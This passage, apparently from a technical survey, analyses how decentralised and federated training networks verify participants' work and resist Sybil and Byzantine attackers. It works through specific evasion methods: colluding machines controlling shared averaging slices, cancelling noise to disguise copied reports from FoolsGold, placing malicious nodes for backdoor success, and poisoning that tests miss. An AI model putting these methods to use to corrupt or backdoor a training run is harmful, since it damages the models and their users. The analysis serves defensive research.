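*TAO* (2025) describes a dispute protocol that doesn't fix the order of arithmetic and accepts the small differences that result. Each type of operation has its own tolerance, based partly on theoretical limits on rounding error and partly on measured errors. The referee narrows the dispute to one operation and checks whether its result is within the tolerance. Machines can keep their usual software and don't need special hardware. However, honest rounding errors fall in both directions, while an attacker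 could push the error in every operation towards the limit in the same direction. The attack study in *TAO* supports the design's robustness, but that robustness depends on keeping the tolerances tight.

RepOps and *TAO* show that Akbari Nodehi and colleagues go too far in ruling out dispute protocols for approximate arithmetic, although neither reduces the computation that cryptographic proofs require.

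### Re-running a random sample

The server, or someone it trusts, can also repeat a random sample of the work. Re-running 5 per cent of a machine's rounds adds only 5 per cent to the computing. A machine that skips its work in 60 rounds then has less than a 5 per cent chance of going unnoticed, because 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.046. But a single false report goes unnoticed 95 per cent of the time. Random checks are therefore much better at catching a player who wants to be paid for doing nothing than one who needs only a single bad update.

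Checking a predictable sample of the work is weaker still. In proof-of-learning, a 2021 method, machines save copies of the model, and a verifier re-runs the stretches in which the parameters changed most. An attacker who knows this can keep every change small. Arun and colleagues report that other researchers have demonstrated many practical attacks on such methods.

*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes a training system for open networks that uses random re-execution. IOTA runs on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays participants for work related to AI. It splits a model into groups of layers, so that no machine has to hold all of it. A central computer, the orchestrator, assigns each machine its part of the model and directs the training. Other computers, the validators, each follow a randomly chosen machine for a while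 and repeat its calculations. The machine doesn't know when a validator is following it, and its pay depends on how much work it completed during that period.

Validators allow for rounding by comparing results with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction. This measure alone can miss large errors. If a machine multiplies its whole output by ten, the similarity is still 1. If it changes one entry from 1 to 11 in a list of a million ones, the similarity only falls to about 0.99995. A large error in a single parameter can get past Krum in the same way. A validator should therefore also compare the lengths (norms) of the two results and check the largest difference between matching entries.

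### What IOTA's pairs reveal

After a period of training, the machines that hold the same layer have to average their parameters. IOTA divides the parameters into slices, one for every pair of machines, and both machines in a pair average the same slice. N machines need N(N − 1)/2 slices, so 50 machines need 1,225. Each of the 50 averages 49 slices, one shared with each of the other machines.

If the two results for a slice differ, at least one of the two machines returned a wrong result, by accident or on purpose. A single mismatch doesn't show which machine was wrong, but the full set of mismatches may. Suppose ten of the 50 machines belong to one player and falsify every slice they handle, all using the same false values. Each honest machine then disagrees with ten others, while each of the player's machines disagrees with 40. Quinque and colleagues show a similar case, in which ten deceptive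 machines among 50 stand out in a chart of which machines agree with each other.

The chart identifies the malicious machines only while they are a minority. If the player controls 25 of the 50 machines, they can make every machine disagree with 25 others, so the two sides look the same. With more than 25, the honest machines look like the malicious ones.

A careful player would falsify only the slices for which it controls both machines, so that both report the same false result and there is no mismatch. Two machines are enough for this. The table shows how many slices a player could falsify this way.

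| Player's machines, out of 50 | Slices it controls | Share of the layer's parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.08% |
| 10 | 45 | 3.7% |
| 18 | 153 | 12.5% |
| 25 | 300 | 24.5% |

Quinque and colleagues argue that the scheme prevents collusion because each machine knows only its own slices. This may stop strangers from finding each other, but a player who owns two machines can compare their lists and see which slice they share. The researchers also calculate that the system tolerates a failure rate of up to 35 per cent, but that figure is for machines that stop working. At that rate, about 12 per cent of the slices go without an average. If one player controlled the same machines, it could set those slices to whatever it liked.

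The pairs also check only the averaging. If a machine uploads false parameters, both members of each pair include them in the average and get the same result. Catching this depends on the random re-runs or on replacing the average with a robust rule, which Quinque and colleagues mention as an option.

If each slice went to three machines instead of two, a player with 35 per cent of the machines would control about 4 per cent of the slices instead of about 12. A validator could also itself average a few slices chosen after the machines had submitted their results. This would take little computation, because one slice is less than a thousandth of the layer.

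### Tracing a bad result through the layers

Quinque and colleagues also propose CLASP, a way to score contributions. Each piece of training data takes a random path through the network, with one machine per layer, and the orchestrator records the path and the final error. A machine that corrupts its output raises the error on every path that includes it. A validator can therefore compare machines by the average error on their paths, an idea related to the Shapley value.

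Their simulation has five layers of five machines each. The error averages 4.5 on an honest path and is 10 per cent higher on a path with a malicious machine. If only one machine is malicious, its average error is 4.95. Machines in other layers share a fifth of their paths with it, so they average 4.59. The honest machines in its own layer never share a path with it, so they average 4.50.

CLASP compares machines with one another, which a coalition can exploit. If one player held all five machines in a layer, every path would include one of them. All 25 machines would average 4.95, so none would stand out. The orchestrator assigns the layers, so a player can't choose to fill one, but a player with many machines might still get most of a layer by chance. Quinque and colleagues explicitly assume that machines in different layers don't coordinate. They left CLASP out of the first release, and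 the simulation draws errors at random instead of training a model.

### Gauntlet

Repeating a calculation shows whether a machine followed instructions, but not whether its report was useful. A machine that used twice as much data as required would fail an exact check, even though its report might be better. Gauntlet, the system described in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025), therefore tests whether each report improves the model. It also runs on Bittensor, and anyone can register.

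A validator takes a machine's report Δ and a random batch of data D, and measures how much the model's error L falls when it applies the report:

score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

Here θ stands for the current parameters, and β is a step size smaller than the normal learning rate. The scores vary a lot from round to round, so the validator uses them only to rank the machines it tests. It then uses these rankings to update a long-term rating for each machine, as in a chess league.

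A machine could get a good score by copying another machine's report, and a player could register twice and send the same report from both machines. Gauntlet therefore assigns each machine its own data for the round. The validator checks whether the machine's report reduces the error more on that data than on other data. It should usually do so if the machine trained on its assigned data, but only about half the time if the report was copied. The validator keeps a running average of these results and multiplies the machine's rating by it. However, the validator doesn't count the size of the difference, so a player might pass by copying a report and adding a little training on the assigned data.

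Validators also run quick checks on a larger group of machines. A machine loses a quarter of its running average if it sends its report late, uses the wrong format or holds an outdated copy of the model. Five failures in a row would leave it with less than a quarter of its original average.

Only the 15 machines with the highest scores affect the model. The system scales their reports to equal length before averaging them, so that none can dominate by sending huge values. Payments grow with the square of the gap between a machine's score and the lowest score. Lidin and colleagues chose this rule to persuade someone with ten GPUs to run one strong machine instead of ten weak ones. It does less to deter a player who can afford ten strong machines, who might then take ten of the 15 places.

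They used Gauntlet to train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. On three standard tests, it scored within half a percentage point of a model they trained conventionally for the same number of steps. The comparison is loose because participants chose how much data to use. The total may have been between 100 and 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words), while the conventional model was trained on 120 billion.

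In simulations, a machine using twice the data got a higher rating, and one working from an outdated model got a lower one. Neither simulation included a deliberate attacker. Lidin and colleagues say that scaling the reports greatly reduced the effect of Byzantine machines, but give no figures. They also acknowledge that the system can miss malicious behaviour, and that a machine can do harm with one bad report before its rating falls.

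### The larger runs of 2026

Two much larger open runs followed in 2026. The table compares them with the first Gauntlet run.

| Model | Parameters | Training data | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templar-1B (2025) | 1.2 billion | 100–200 billion tokens | Best 15 machines per round |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | Average of 16.9 participants per round, at least 70 in all |
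| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens | 330 contributed machines over 40 days |

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used Gauntlet again. Their model answered 67.1 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 per cent for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a model of about the same size trained on almost twice as much data. It did worse on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with 80.6 per cent to LLaMA's 84.3. LLaMA-2 was released in 2023, so these results show that an open network can train a large model competently, but not that it can match the best current ones.

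Anyone could register for Covenant-72B, but each participant was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, which few people own. On average, 24.4 participants submitted reports in each round and Gauntlet used 16.9 of the reports, with a maximum of 20. Lidin and colleagues counted 70 registrations and describe this as the minimum number of different participants, because a registration can change hands. But one player can hold several registrations, so the number of independent players might be lower than 70.

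Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe the system used to train Pluralis-8B. Most contributors used consumer GPUs on home or office internet connections. The training error stayed close to that of a conventional run, and the system was 63 per cent as efficient as a data centre.

Agora relies on controlling who can join. A single service, the Authorizer, tests each machine's hardware and connection, verifies that it runs an unmodified copy of the software, and issues a credential that expires unless the service renews it. Pluralis, the company running the project, lets only its own machines hold the first and last parts of the model and do the averaging.

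These precautions limit the damage a contributor can do, but they don't check the work. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that once a machine has joined, the operator has no direct way to confirm it is doing its job. The averaging also gives more weight to machines that report processing more data, so an attacker who got past the software check could gain influence by overstating that amount.

### When the checker belongs to the coalition

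Most of these checks depend on someone doing them honestly. An attacker's validator can approve false work or tell an accomplice when a check is coming. In the first Gauntlet run, the validator with the largest deposit supplied the list of 15 machines whose reports counted, so a player with enough money could have chosen the list. IOTA similarly depends on its orchestrator, and Agora depends on Pluralis.

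Cryptographic proofs avoid this objection because anyone can check a proof and get the same answer. Dispute protocols answer it in part, because they need only one honest checker. Suppose a server picks ten machines at random to do the same calculation and a referee settles any disagreement. A player who controls half of all the machines has less than a one in a thousand chance of controlling all ten, but the chance rises to about 35 per cent if the player controls 90 per cent of the machines.

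With proofs, the designer therefore doesn't have to limit how many machines the attacker controls. With methods that need less computation, the designer still has to limit the attacker's share of the checkers, although the limit can be much higher than one half. The operator can avoid this problem by doing some checks on its own computers, but then everyone else has to trust the operator.

### Correct work on poisoned data

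A machine can also follow its instructions exactly and still do harm. Suppose a participant labels pictures of cats as dogs and then computes the correct gradient from the mislabeled data. A proof would confirm the calculation, a referee would find no error, and a validator who repeated the work with the same data would get the same result.

If the training data is public, the operator can decide which data each machine uses. The client in *Verde* does this, and the referee can detect a machine that substitutes its own data. Gauntlet also assigns data, but its test is statistical. Assigning data doesn't help if someone has planted false material in the public data.

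In federated learning, each participant's data is private, so nobody else can inspect it or repeat the work. The server can still test the resulting model. *Resilient Federated Chain* divides the participants into pools, each of which trains its own version of the model. The network tests all the versions on public data and keeps the best one for the next round. If the poisoned machines are all in a few pools, the network discards their work.

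Whether that happens depends on how many machines are malicious. Suppose 100 machines are split at random into ten pools of ten. If ten machines are malicious, at least one pool almost certainly has none of them. If 30 are malicious, the chance of such a pool is only about one in five. Pools with one or two malicious machines may still produce usable models, especially if they use a robust aggregation rule, which *Resilient Federated Chain* also allows.

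Tests of the model can also miss a backdoor, and so can Gauntlet. If the test data doesn't contain the backdoor's trigger, a model with the backdoor can score as well as one without it. *Resilient Federated Chain* lets the network replace accuracy with another measure for this reason, but the designer has to anticipate the kind of attack.

### A design for work that others can repeat

Verification is best suited to training on public data, where anyone can repeat a machine's work. The operator should assign the data and require each machine to publish hashes of its intermediate results before it learns which ones will be checked. The operator should then re-run a small random sample on its own computers and let anyone challenge the rest. If the machines have different hardware, the referee should accept differences between their results within a tight tolerance. The operator should also keep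 earlier copies of the model so it can restore one if a challenge succeeds. Proofs are worthwhile only for small, valuable calculations.

The operator should also score each report by its effect on the model's error, as Gauntlet does, because a correctly calculated report may still be useless. It should then combine the accepted reports with a trimmed mean or a median instead of an average, because random checks will miss most single false reports and these robust rules limit the harm each one can do. When the data is private, nobody else can repeat the work, so the robust rule has to be the main defence.

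## How many machines one player can hold

The median protects a model only while the attacker holds fewer than half of the machines, and Bulyan only while the attacker holds fewer than a quarter. The theorems assume the attacker stays below such a limit. In practice, that depends on what another machine costs the attacker and whether anyone can tell that it belongs to the same player. The game of coding depends less on such a limit because extra identities don't change its equilibrium for single numbers, but it still needs at least one honest machine.

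A player can take over other people's machines or register new ones. To hold 20 per cent of a network of a million phones, a player has to take over 200,000 of them. A player who instead adds fake phones to the million real ones needs 250,000 for the same share, because each addition also enlarges the network. In an open network with only 20 participants, a player who registers 20 new machines holds half.

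### Douceur's argument

Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a large network can't limit each player to one identity unless a trusted authority vouches for the identities. Participants see only messages, so the only direct way to prove that two identities belong to two computers is to have them complete a task that one computer couldn't, such as solving two hard puzzles within a time limit.

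This test has two weaknesses. It has to be easy enough for the weakest computer that the network wants to admit, so a player whose computer is 100 times as powerful can pass it under 100 names. The network also has to test everyone at the same moment, because otherwise a player can use one computer to pass the test under any number of names, one after another. A storage test avoids the second weakness. The network gives each participant a large block of random data and keeps asking for excerpts, so the disk space stays occupied. But the block has to fill most of the disk, which leaves little room for useful work.

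Participants could instead accept anyone for whom enough existing members vouch. If 50 members must vouch for each newcomer, a player with 50 identities can admit any number of others. Even a player who can pass only one test at a time can exploit vouching if the honest members test newcomers at different times. With 1,000 honest members, the player can present a different name to each group of 50 and end up with 20 identities. A network that tolerates a third of its identities being malicious could then tolerate only one malicious participant in 60.

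Douceur concludes that identities are reliable without an authority only if all participants have nearly equal resources, test one another simultaneously, and require more vouchers than there are malicious members. He considers these conditions unrealistic for a large network. He also points out that some networks implicitly rely on an authority. A network that identifies computers by their internet addresses, for example, depends on the organisation that allocates them, and a change in the allocation can remove the protection.

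*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that about half of the papers it covered either recommended certification by an authority or offered no solution. Certification can eliminate the attack only if the authority gives each player exactly one identity, and the survey notes that Douceur doesn't explain how to ensure this.

### What a second identity costs

A consortium of hospitals can check its members against public records and sign contracts with them, which makes it hard to invent a false member. The Authorizer in Agora tests each machine's hardware and software but not who owns it, so one player could get many genuine machines approved.

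Proof of work, which Bitcoin uses, requires participants to solve puzzles by trial and error. Influence then depends on computing power, and a player gains nothing by splitting that power among several identities. In a training network, the training itself can serve as the work. But if a round allows 20 minutes for a task and a player's machine needs only five, that machine can do the task for four identities.

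Requiring a deposit, or stake, similarly limits a player's influence by how much money they have. If influence is proportional to the deposit, splitting it among many wallets gains nothing, and a player who wants half the influence needs as much stake as everyone else together. Unlike the electricity spent on puzzles, the deposit still belongs to the player afterwards unless the network confiscates it, and the player may be able to sell it, perhaps at a lower price.

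Proof of personhood aims to give each person one identity. World ID, for example, photographs people's irises and converts the images into unique identifiers. This would stop one person from registering a thousand times, though they could still pay others to register. It also suits phones better than data centres, where a single legitimate participant may own hundreds of machines.

### Machines that report too alike

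A server can also look for identities that behave like copies of one another. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) showed how few copies an attacker may need. They used ten honest machines, each holding images of only one digit, to train a model to recognize handwritten digits. The attacker's machines held images of 1 labelled as 7. With one such machine, the model read 35.9 per cent of 1s as 7s. With two, that share rose to 96.2 per cent, while the model's accuracy on the other digits fell by less than two percentage points.

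The attacker held only two of the 12 machines, but just one honest machine had any images of the digit 1. With plain averaging and unequal data, the attacker has to outnumber only the honest machines whose data includes its target.

Fung and colleagues' defence, FoolsGold, gives less weight to machines whose reports point in similar directions:

1. Add up each machine's reports so far, and compute the cosine similarity between every pair of totals.
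2. Find each machine's highest similarity to any other, and subtract it from 1 to get a weight. If a machine resembles another that has an even closer match elsewhere, reduce the similarity first, so that an honest machine doesn't suffer for resembling one of the copies.
3. Divide all the weights by the largest, then apply a formula that pushes low weights to 0 and high ones to 1.

Suppose two malicious machines have a similarity of 0.95, while no honest machine has a similarity above 0.2. The weights are 0.05 for the malicious machines and 0.8 for the honest ones, which become 0.06 and 1 after the division. The formula then reduces the malicious machines' weight to 0, so the server ignores them.

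FoolsGold needs no limit on the number of malicious machines. In one test it withstood 990 of them against ten honest ones, and larger groups of copies were easier to detect. It did worst against a single attacker, because there were no copies to detect. In a test with records of network traffic, it also penalised an honest machine by mistake. The server has to see every report separately, which rules out encryption schemes that reveal only the total.

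A player who knows the method can disguise the copies. If the harmful report is a, one machine can send a + ζ and the other a − ζ, where ζ is noise. The noise cancels when the server adds the reports. If a and ζ have equal lengths and are at right angles, the similarity between the two reports is zero. Fresh noise in each round would largely average out of the totals, so the player would have to reuse the same ζ. Fung and colleagues limit this trick by comparing only the entries that matter most to the model, but noise in those entries can cancel too.

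FoolsGold is also hard to reconcile with the advice from the worst-case view, because Krum works best when honest reports agree, while FoolsGold relies on them differing. ProDiGy is designed to use both agreement and difference between reports, and *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) adapts FoolsGold to networks without a server, but neither method can identify a player whose machines send reports that differ enough from one another.

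### The sceptics' case

Most papers on attacks assume the attacker controls at least 20 per cent of the machines. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that this is unrealistic for the systems companies run. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25 per cent of them would control about 250 million phones.

They propose much lower limits for systems that train on phones. An attacker who can only corrupt the data on a phone might reach 0.1 per cent of the machines. One who changes the reports directly has to break into the phone's operating system, and might reach 0.01 per cent. Such an attacker could rent access to phones that criminals already control, hide malicious code in a popular app, or buy phones at about $25 each. At that price, 0.01 per cent of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, and 25 per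 cent would cost more than $6 billion.

The attacker would then have to evade antivirus software and keep its code working with an app that changes often, which takes skilled engineers. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that people with this much access could make money more directly, by stealing passwords or holding data to ransom. An employee of the company that makes the app might control more than 10 per cent of the machines, but could probably take over the server too. In that case, no aggregation rule would help.

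Groups of banks or hospitals that train a model together have at most about 100 members, so the percentages for phones don't apply to them. In a group of ten banks, an intruder who takes over one controls 10 per cent of the machines. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider direct manipulation unlikely in such groups, however, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software.

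They tested their limits with plain averaging. The table shows the model's percentage accuracy on handwritten characters, small photographs and shopping records.

| Data | No attack | False data on 0.1% of machines | False reports from 0.01% of machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues call this "highly robust", which is hard to reconcile with the last column. They also say that a fall in accuracy from 85 per cent to between 78 and 82 would matter to a company. Their results for simple defences are more convincing. Even with 1 per cent of machines malicious, existing robust rules lost less than a point of accuracy in most settings. Capping the length of each report worked as well as the elaborate rules and takes almost no computation.

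They also say their results contradict the claim that one malicious machine can defeat the average. Blanchard and colleagues proved that claim for a single round in which the malicious machine reports. A phone system selects only a few machines per round, so most rounds may include no malicious machine. If the system selects 50 machines per round and 0.01 per cent of all machines are malicious, about one round in 200 includes one.

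Random selection helps the defender less when the attacker's share is large. If 30 per cent of all machines are malicious, they form a majority of the 50 selected in about one round in a thousand. At 40 per cent, they do so in about one round in 17. A designer who relies on the median therefore has to keep the attacker's overall share well below half.

The low limits are estimates from surveys and discussions among experts, not measurements, and two of the four authors worked at Google. The estimates also assume that the company already prevents Sybil attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that if someone could run millions of fake accounts, the company should fix its identity checks before it trains models this way. That is sensible advice, but it means the figure of 0.01 per cent applies only to systems whose checks work.

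### Fake machines and open registration

In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) accept much of the sceptics' case. They argue that an attacker who controlled 20 per cent of a million devices would struggle to keep them communicating with one another. Their own attack removes the need for this communication, but the attacker must still control the devices.

Two other attacks, MPAF and PoisonedFL, use fake participants instead of phones the attacker has broken into. An attacker can run many simulated phones on one computer, so each costs far less than $25. The server may detect them if it requires proof that a report came from a real phone. The share of participants an attacker could realistically control in a phone system therefore depends heavily on how good this check is, and the cost of breaking into phones matters only if the check works.

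Open training networks let strangers join by design, and the main barrier to joining is the price of hardware. A player with a small data centre could have run ten participants in Covenant-72B, which would have taken 80 B200 GPUs. If those ten had outscored the others, they would have supplied half of the 20 reports that could count in a round.

### Stake in Bittensor

A few participants can control a network that weights votes by stake, even if thousands take part. Bittensor caps each machine's score at the highest value supported by validators who together hold at least half of the stake. This prevents validators with a minority of the stake from inflating an accomplice's score, but those with a majority can decide every score.

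Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, measured who held this stake between March 2023 and 12 February 2025. Their data covered 121,567 wallets (blockchain accounts) and all 64 active subnets, which are separate markets for different AI tasks. In more than half of the subnets, under 1 per cent of wallets held a majority of the stake. In the median subnet, the richest 1 per cent of wallets held 90 per cent of the stake. They held less than half in only three subnets.

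Lui and Sun also calculated a standard index of concentration, the sum of the squared shares. For stake, the median was 0.089, about what 11 wallets with equal stakes would give. Concentration was lower in older subnets and in those with more wallets.

These figures count wallets rather than people, so they don't show how many players would have to cooperate. One player can own several wallets, which would make control more concentrated than it looks. A validator's stake can also include deposits from many other people, and the validator votes with those deposits until their owners move them elsewhere. The total of 121,567 wallets covers nearly two years and may include some that had stopped taking part, but in snapshots of single days, weeks and months, the median share of wallets needed for a majority was still only 1 to 2 per cent.

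Lui and Sun both work for FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI, so they have a commercial interest in a rival's weaknesses. Bittensor changed its reward system on 13 February 2025, the day after their data end. Until then, the 64 largest validators had decided how much of the network's new money each subnet received. Lui and Sun expected the change to affect concentration, so their figures can't establish who controlled the network during the larger training runs of 2026.

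They propose capping the stake counted for each wallet at the 88th percentile. In their data, this would have raised the share of wallets needed for a majority to about 20 per cent. They calculated this from the existing wallets, but owners could respond to the cap by splitting their stakes. If the cap were 100 tokens, a player with 1,000 tokens in one wallet would have a vote of 100, and could restore it to 1,000 by dividing the tokens among ten wallets. They also propose counting a power of each stake, such as its square root, but this has the same problem. One wallet with 1,000 tokens would have a vote of about 32, and ten wallets with 100 each would have 100. Any rule that favours small wallets rewards a player for creating more of them, unless the network knows who owns each one.

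### Where the machines are

With a central server, every report reaches the whole model in one step, so it doesn't matter which machines the player holds. In peer-to-peer learning, false values have to spread from neighbour to neighbour, so the harm a machine can do depends on its position in the network.

Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, calculate how much harm to expect from a given set of machines. Let W be a table whose entry in row i and column k is the weight that machine i gives to the values from machine k. The entries of W² then show how much influence travels between machines in two steps, those of W³ in three, and so on. For T rounds of training, they compute

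W + W² + … + Wᵀ

and add up the entries that lead from the player's machines to each honest machine. The average over the honest machines is the set's score.

Suppose five machines form a line and each gives a weight of one third to every neighbour. A player at the end of the line scores 0.19 after two rounds, and a player in the middle scores 0.33. Testing every set of machines would take too long in a large network, so Gabrielli and Tolomei add machines one at a time, always choosing the one that raises the score most, then try swapping machines until no swap improves the score.

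The tests used networks of 50 machines, five of them malicious, which learned to recognize handwritten digits over 30 rounds. The table compares random positions for the malicious machines with the positions the method chose, when the honest machines used plain averaging. A core–periphery network has a few well-connected machines with the rest around them, a scale-free network has a few hubs, and a dragonfly network connects its groups evenly.

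| Network | Accuracy lost, random positions | Accuracy lost, chosen positions | Backdoor success, random positions | Backdoor success, chosen positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core–periphery | 13.1 points | 20.8 points | 17.0% | 60.6% |
| Scale-free | 14.1 points | 20.5 points | 19.7% | 59.5% |
| Dragonfly | 19.8 points | 20.8 points | 41.4% | 45.3% |

Position mattered most where a few machines had many more connections than the others. It also mattered under BALANCE, a robust rule that has each machine reject models too different from its own. With four malicious machines out of 20 in a ring, a backdoor worked 16.0 per cent of the time when those machines were in the positions BALANCE's designers had used, and 82.4 per cent of the time when they were in the chosen positions. In a randomly connected network, the success rate rose from 39.2 to 99.8 per cent.

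An honest majority in the whole network doesn't guarantee one around each machine. In a ring, a player can surround an honest machine by controlling only its two neighbours. Gabrielli and Tolomei's experiments were small and used an easy task, and they assumed that the network's connections never changed and that the attacker knew them. An operator could make it harder for an attacker to get good positions by assigning neighbours at random and changing them often, although Gabrielli and Tolomei didn't test this.

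### Evidence for a realistic share

A company could test its identity checks for phones by trying to register a known number of simulated and modified phones over several months. The proportion admitted would show whether it is cheaper for an attacker to create fake participants or take over real phones. To estimate how many phones an attacker could take over, researchers would also need to know what proportion of the phones that take part in training are infected with malware that can alter an app's reports.

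For a group of companies, what matters is how many members one intrusion could reach. If ten banks use the same contractor to run their training software, an attacker who breaks into the contractor may reach all ten. An audit of shared suppliers, passwords and administrators would give a better estimate of this number than a percentage taken from phone networks.

In open networks, investigators could group wallets that pay one another, register together or share internet addresses. This would give a minimum for the largest player's share, since a careful player would hide such links. Investigators would need to repeat the count whenever the reward rules change, and consider it alongside the current price of enough stake or hardware to gain control. For peer-to-peer training, they would also need maps of real networks and records of how newcomers get their neighbours, because the same number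 of machines can be harmless or decisive depending on their position in the network.

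## What coordination adds to the number of machines

A player who owns ten machines can make them act together, while ten strangers with one malicious machine each may not know about one another. The worst-case proofs apply in both cases, because they cover anything that f machines might report. But some defences depend on the difference. FoolsGold looks for machines that behave like copies of one another, and an operator might hope that attackers who can't communicate will do little harm. Whether such defences make sense depends on how much of the damage comes from the number of machines and how much from their acting together.

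### Flipping a coin together

The oldest results concern a simpler task than training, in which a group tries to produce a random bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, by exchanging messages that everyone can read. Some members secretly want a particular result, and they can wait to read the honest members' messages before sending their own. Ben-Or and Linial introduced this setting in 1985, according to *Adaptively Secure Coin-Flipping, Revisited* (2015).

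Suppose 101 members each toss a coin and the majority decides. If ten of them always vote 1 instead, the chance that 1 wins rises from 50 to about 85 per cent. With 10,001 members, a hundred who always vote 1, or about 1 per cent, have almost the same effect, because the honest votes nearly balance. The malicious members don't need to communicate, but they need to want the same result. If half of them always vote 1 and half always vote 0, the two results stay equally likely.

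Under other rules a common goal isn't enough. Suppose the result is 1 whenever the number of 1s is odd. A single malicious member who votes last can always choose the result. Now suppose there are two who both want a 1 but don't know about each other. Each reads the honest votes and casts the vote that would make the total odd. If the honest total is already odd, both vote 0 and the result is 1. If it is even, both vote 1 and the result is 0. The result is the same as it would be without them, so the coin is as fair as before. If they had agreed in advance that one of them would always vote 0, the other could have chosen the result every time.

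Which members are malicious can also matter. A rule called "tribes" could divide 616 members into 88 groups of seven and give a 1 if any group votes 1 unanimously. If every member votes 0 or 1 with equal probability, the result is 1 almost exactly half the time. Seven malicious members can force a 1 every time if they fill one group, but if they are in seven different groups and all vote 1, they raise the chance only to 53 per cent.

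Kahn, Kalai and Linial proved in 1988 that for any rule that combines one bit from each of n members into a fair result, some coalition of order n/log n members can almost completely control the result. The coalition's share of the group shrinks as the group grows. *Biasing Boolean Functions and Collective Coin-Flipping Protocols over Arbitrary Product Distributions* (2019) extends such results to members whose bits are biased, including in protocols with several rounds.

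More rounds help the honest members. *Improved Bounds for Coin Flipping, Leader Election, and Random Selection* (2025) shows that if each of n members sends one bit per round, the group needs at least log* n rounds, less a constant, to withstand a coalition that holds a fixed share of the group. Here log* n is the number of times the logarithm must be applied, starting from n, before the result is 1 or less. For a million members log* n is 5, so whether the theorem rules out anything in a group of realistic size depends on the constant.

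Nearly all coin-tossing protocols with several rounds first elect a leader, which then tosses the coin alone. This works if the attacker has to choose which machines to control at the start. An attacker who can take over machines during the protocol, like the one Chen and colleagues assume in training, can wait for the election and then take over the leader.

### Raising the chance of a bad model

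Training also depends on chance, so two runs of the same program can draw different samples and produce different models, some of them bad. *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2018) applies the coin-flipping results to training. Ben-Or and Linial had shown that if an outcome has probability μ, some set of k out of m participants can raise that probability to at least μ^(1 − k/m), but their attack could take too long to compute in practice.

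Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2019), in *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks*, prove essentially the same bound for an attack that a computer can run in a reasonable time. The bad result can be anything that the attacker chooses, such as a model that misclassifies one particular picture. The attacker can raise its probability from μ to about

μ^(1 − p·k/m)

or more. Here p, between 0 and 1, limits how far the malicious data may depart from what an honest participant would send. With p = 1 there is no limit. An attacker who controls half the participants can then raise a probability of 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, because the square root of 0.01 is 0.1.

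Suppose that three of ten participants are malicious, and that honest training would produce a bad model 5 per cent of the time. With p = 1, the probability of a bad model rises to 0.05^0.7, or 12.3 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of malicious participants.

| Malicious participants out of ten | Chance of a bad model, p = 1 | Chance of a bad model, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
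| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 12.3% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 22.4% | 10.6% |
| 7 | 40.7% | 14.3% |
| 9 | 74.1% | 19.3% |

These minimums hold for every learning scheme, whatever its aggregation rule or filters, but an attacker can do much better against a weak scheme. The formula guarantees ten malicious voters out of 101 only 54 per cent, but they reached 85 per cent against the majority rule.

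In the attack, a malicious participant considers data it could honestly have sent, simulates how training might continue, and favours data that leads to a bad model. The data is genuine and correctly labelled, so inspecting it does not reveal the attack. The attacker must be able to draw samples like those of every participant, which is a strong assumption. Mahloujifar and colleagues defend it by arguing that an attacker could learn about the others' data over time.

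The malicious participants don't have to communicate during this attack. Each applies the same procedure to what everyone can see, and the procedure doesn't use the identities of the other malicious participants. The theorem therefore gives a minimum for what k participants with a common goal and a common program can achieve. It doesn't measure how much more they could achieve by exchanging messages. They also don't have to be well chosen, since the proof averages over random sets of k participants.

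A designer can respond by making bad models rarer in honest training. If the initial probability of a bad model is one in a million, three malicious participants out of ten raise it to about one in 16,000 under the formula. To keep the risk below 1 per cent with those three present, honest training would have to produce a bad model less than 0.14 per cent of the time.

### Lies that hide in the noise

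The theorem can't show how a particular rule fails, but two papers from 2019 showed how the median and Krum fail when malicious machines all push in the same direction.

*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) points out that earlier proofs limited the distance between a rule's output and the true gradient, but didn't ensure that the output pointed the right way. When the true gradient is short, an output can be close to it and still point in the opposite direction. In the paper's test, 25 machines trained a model on the CIFAR-10 photographs, and the attack began at the 100th pass through the data. Twelve malicious machines (48 per cent) defeated the coordinate-wise median, and 11 (44 per cent) defeated Krum. Each rule is supposed to tolerate that many.

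If 12 of the 25 machines send very low values, the median is the 13th lowest value, which is the lowest of the 13 honest ones. Xie and colleagues prove that this lowest honest value is, on average, at least σ/√12 below the true gradient, where σ is the honest noise. Once the gradient is smaller than about 0.29σ in every parameter, the median on average points backwards. If the noise follows a bell curve, the shift is about 1.67σ, so the median fails earlier in training. With five malicious machines instead of 12, the median would be the eighth lowest of 20 honest values, only about 0.3σ too low. The damage here depends heavily on the number of malicious machines, and coordination adds only the agreement to send low values.

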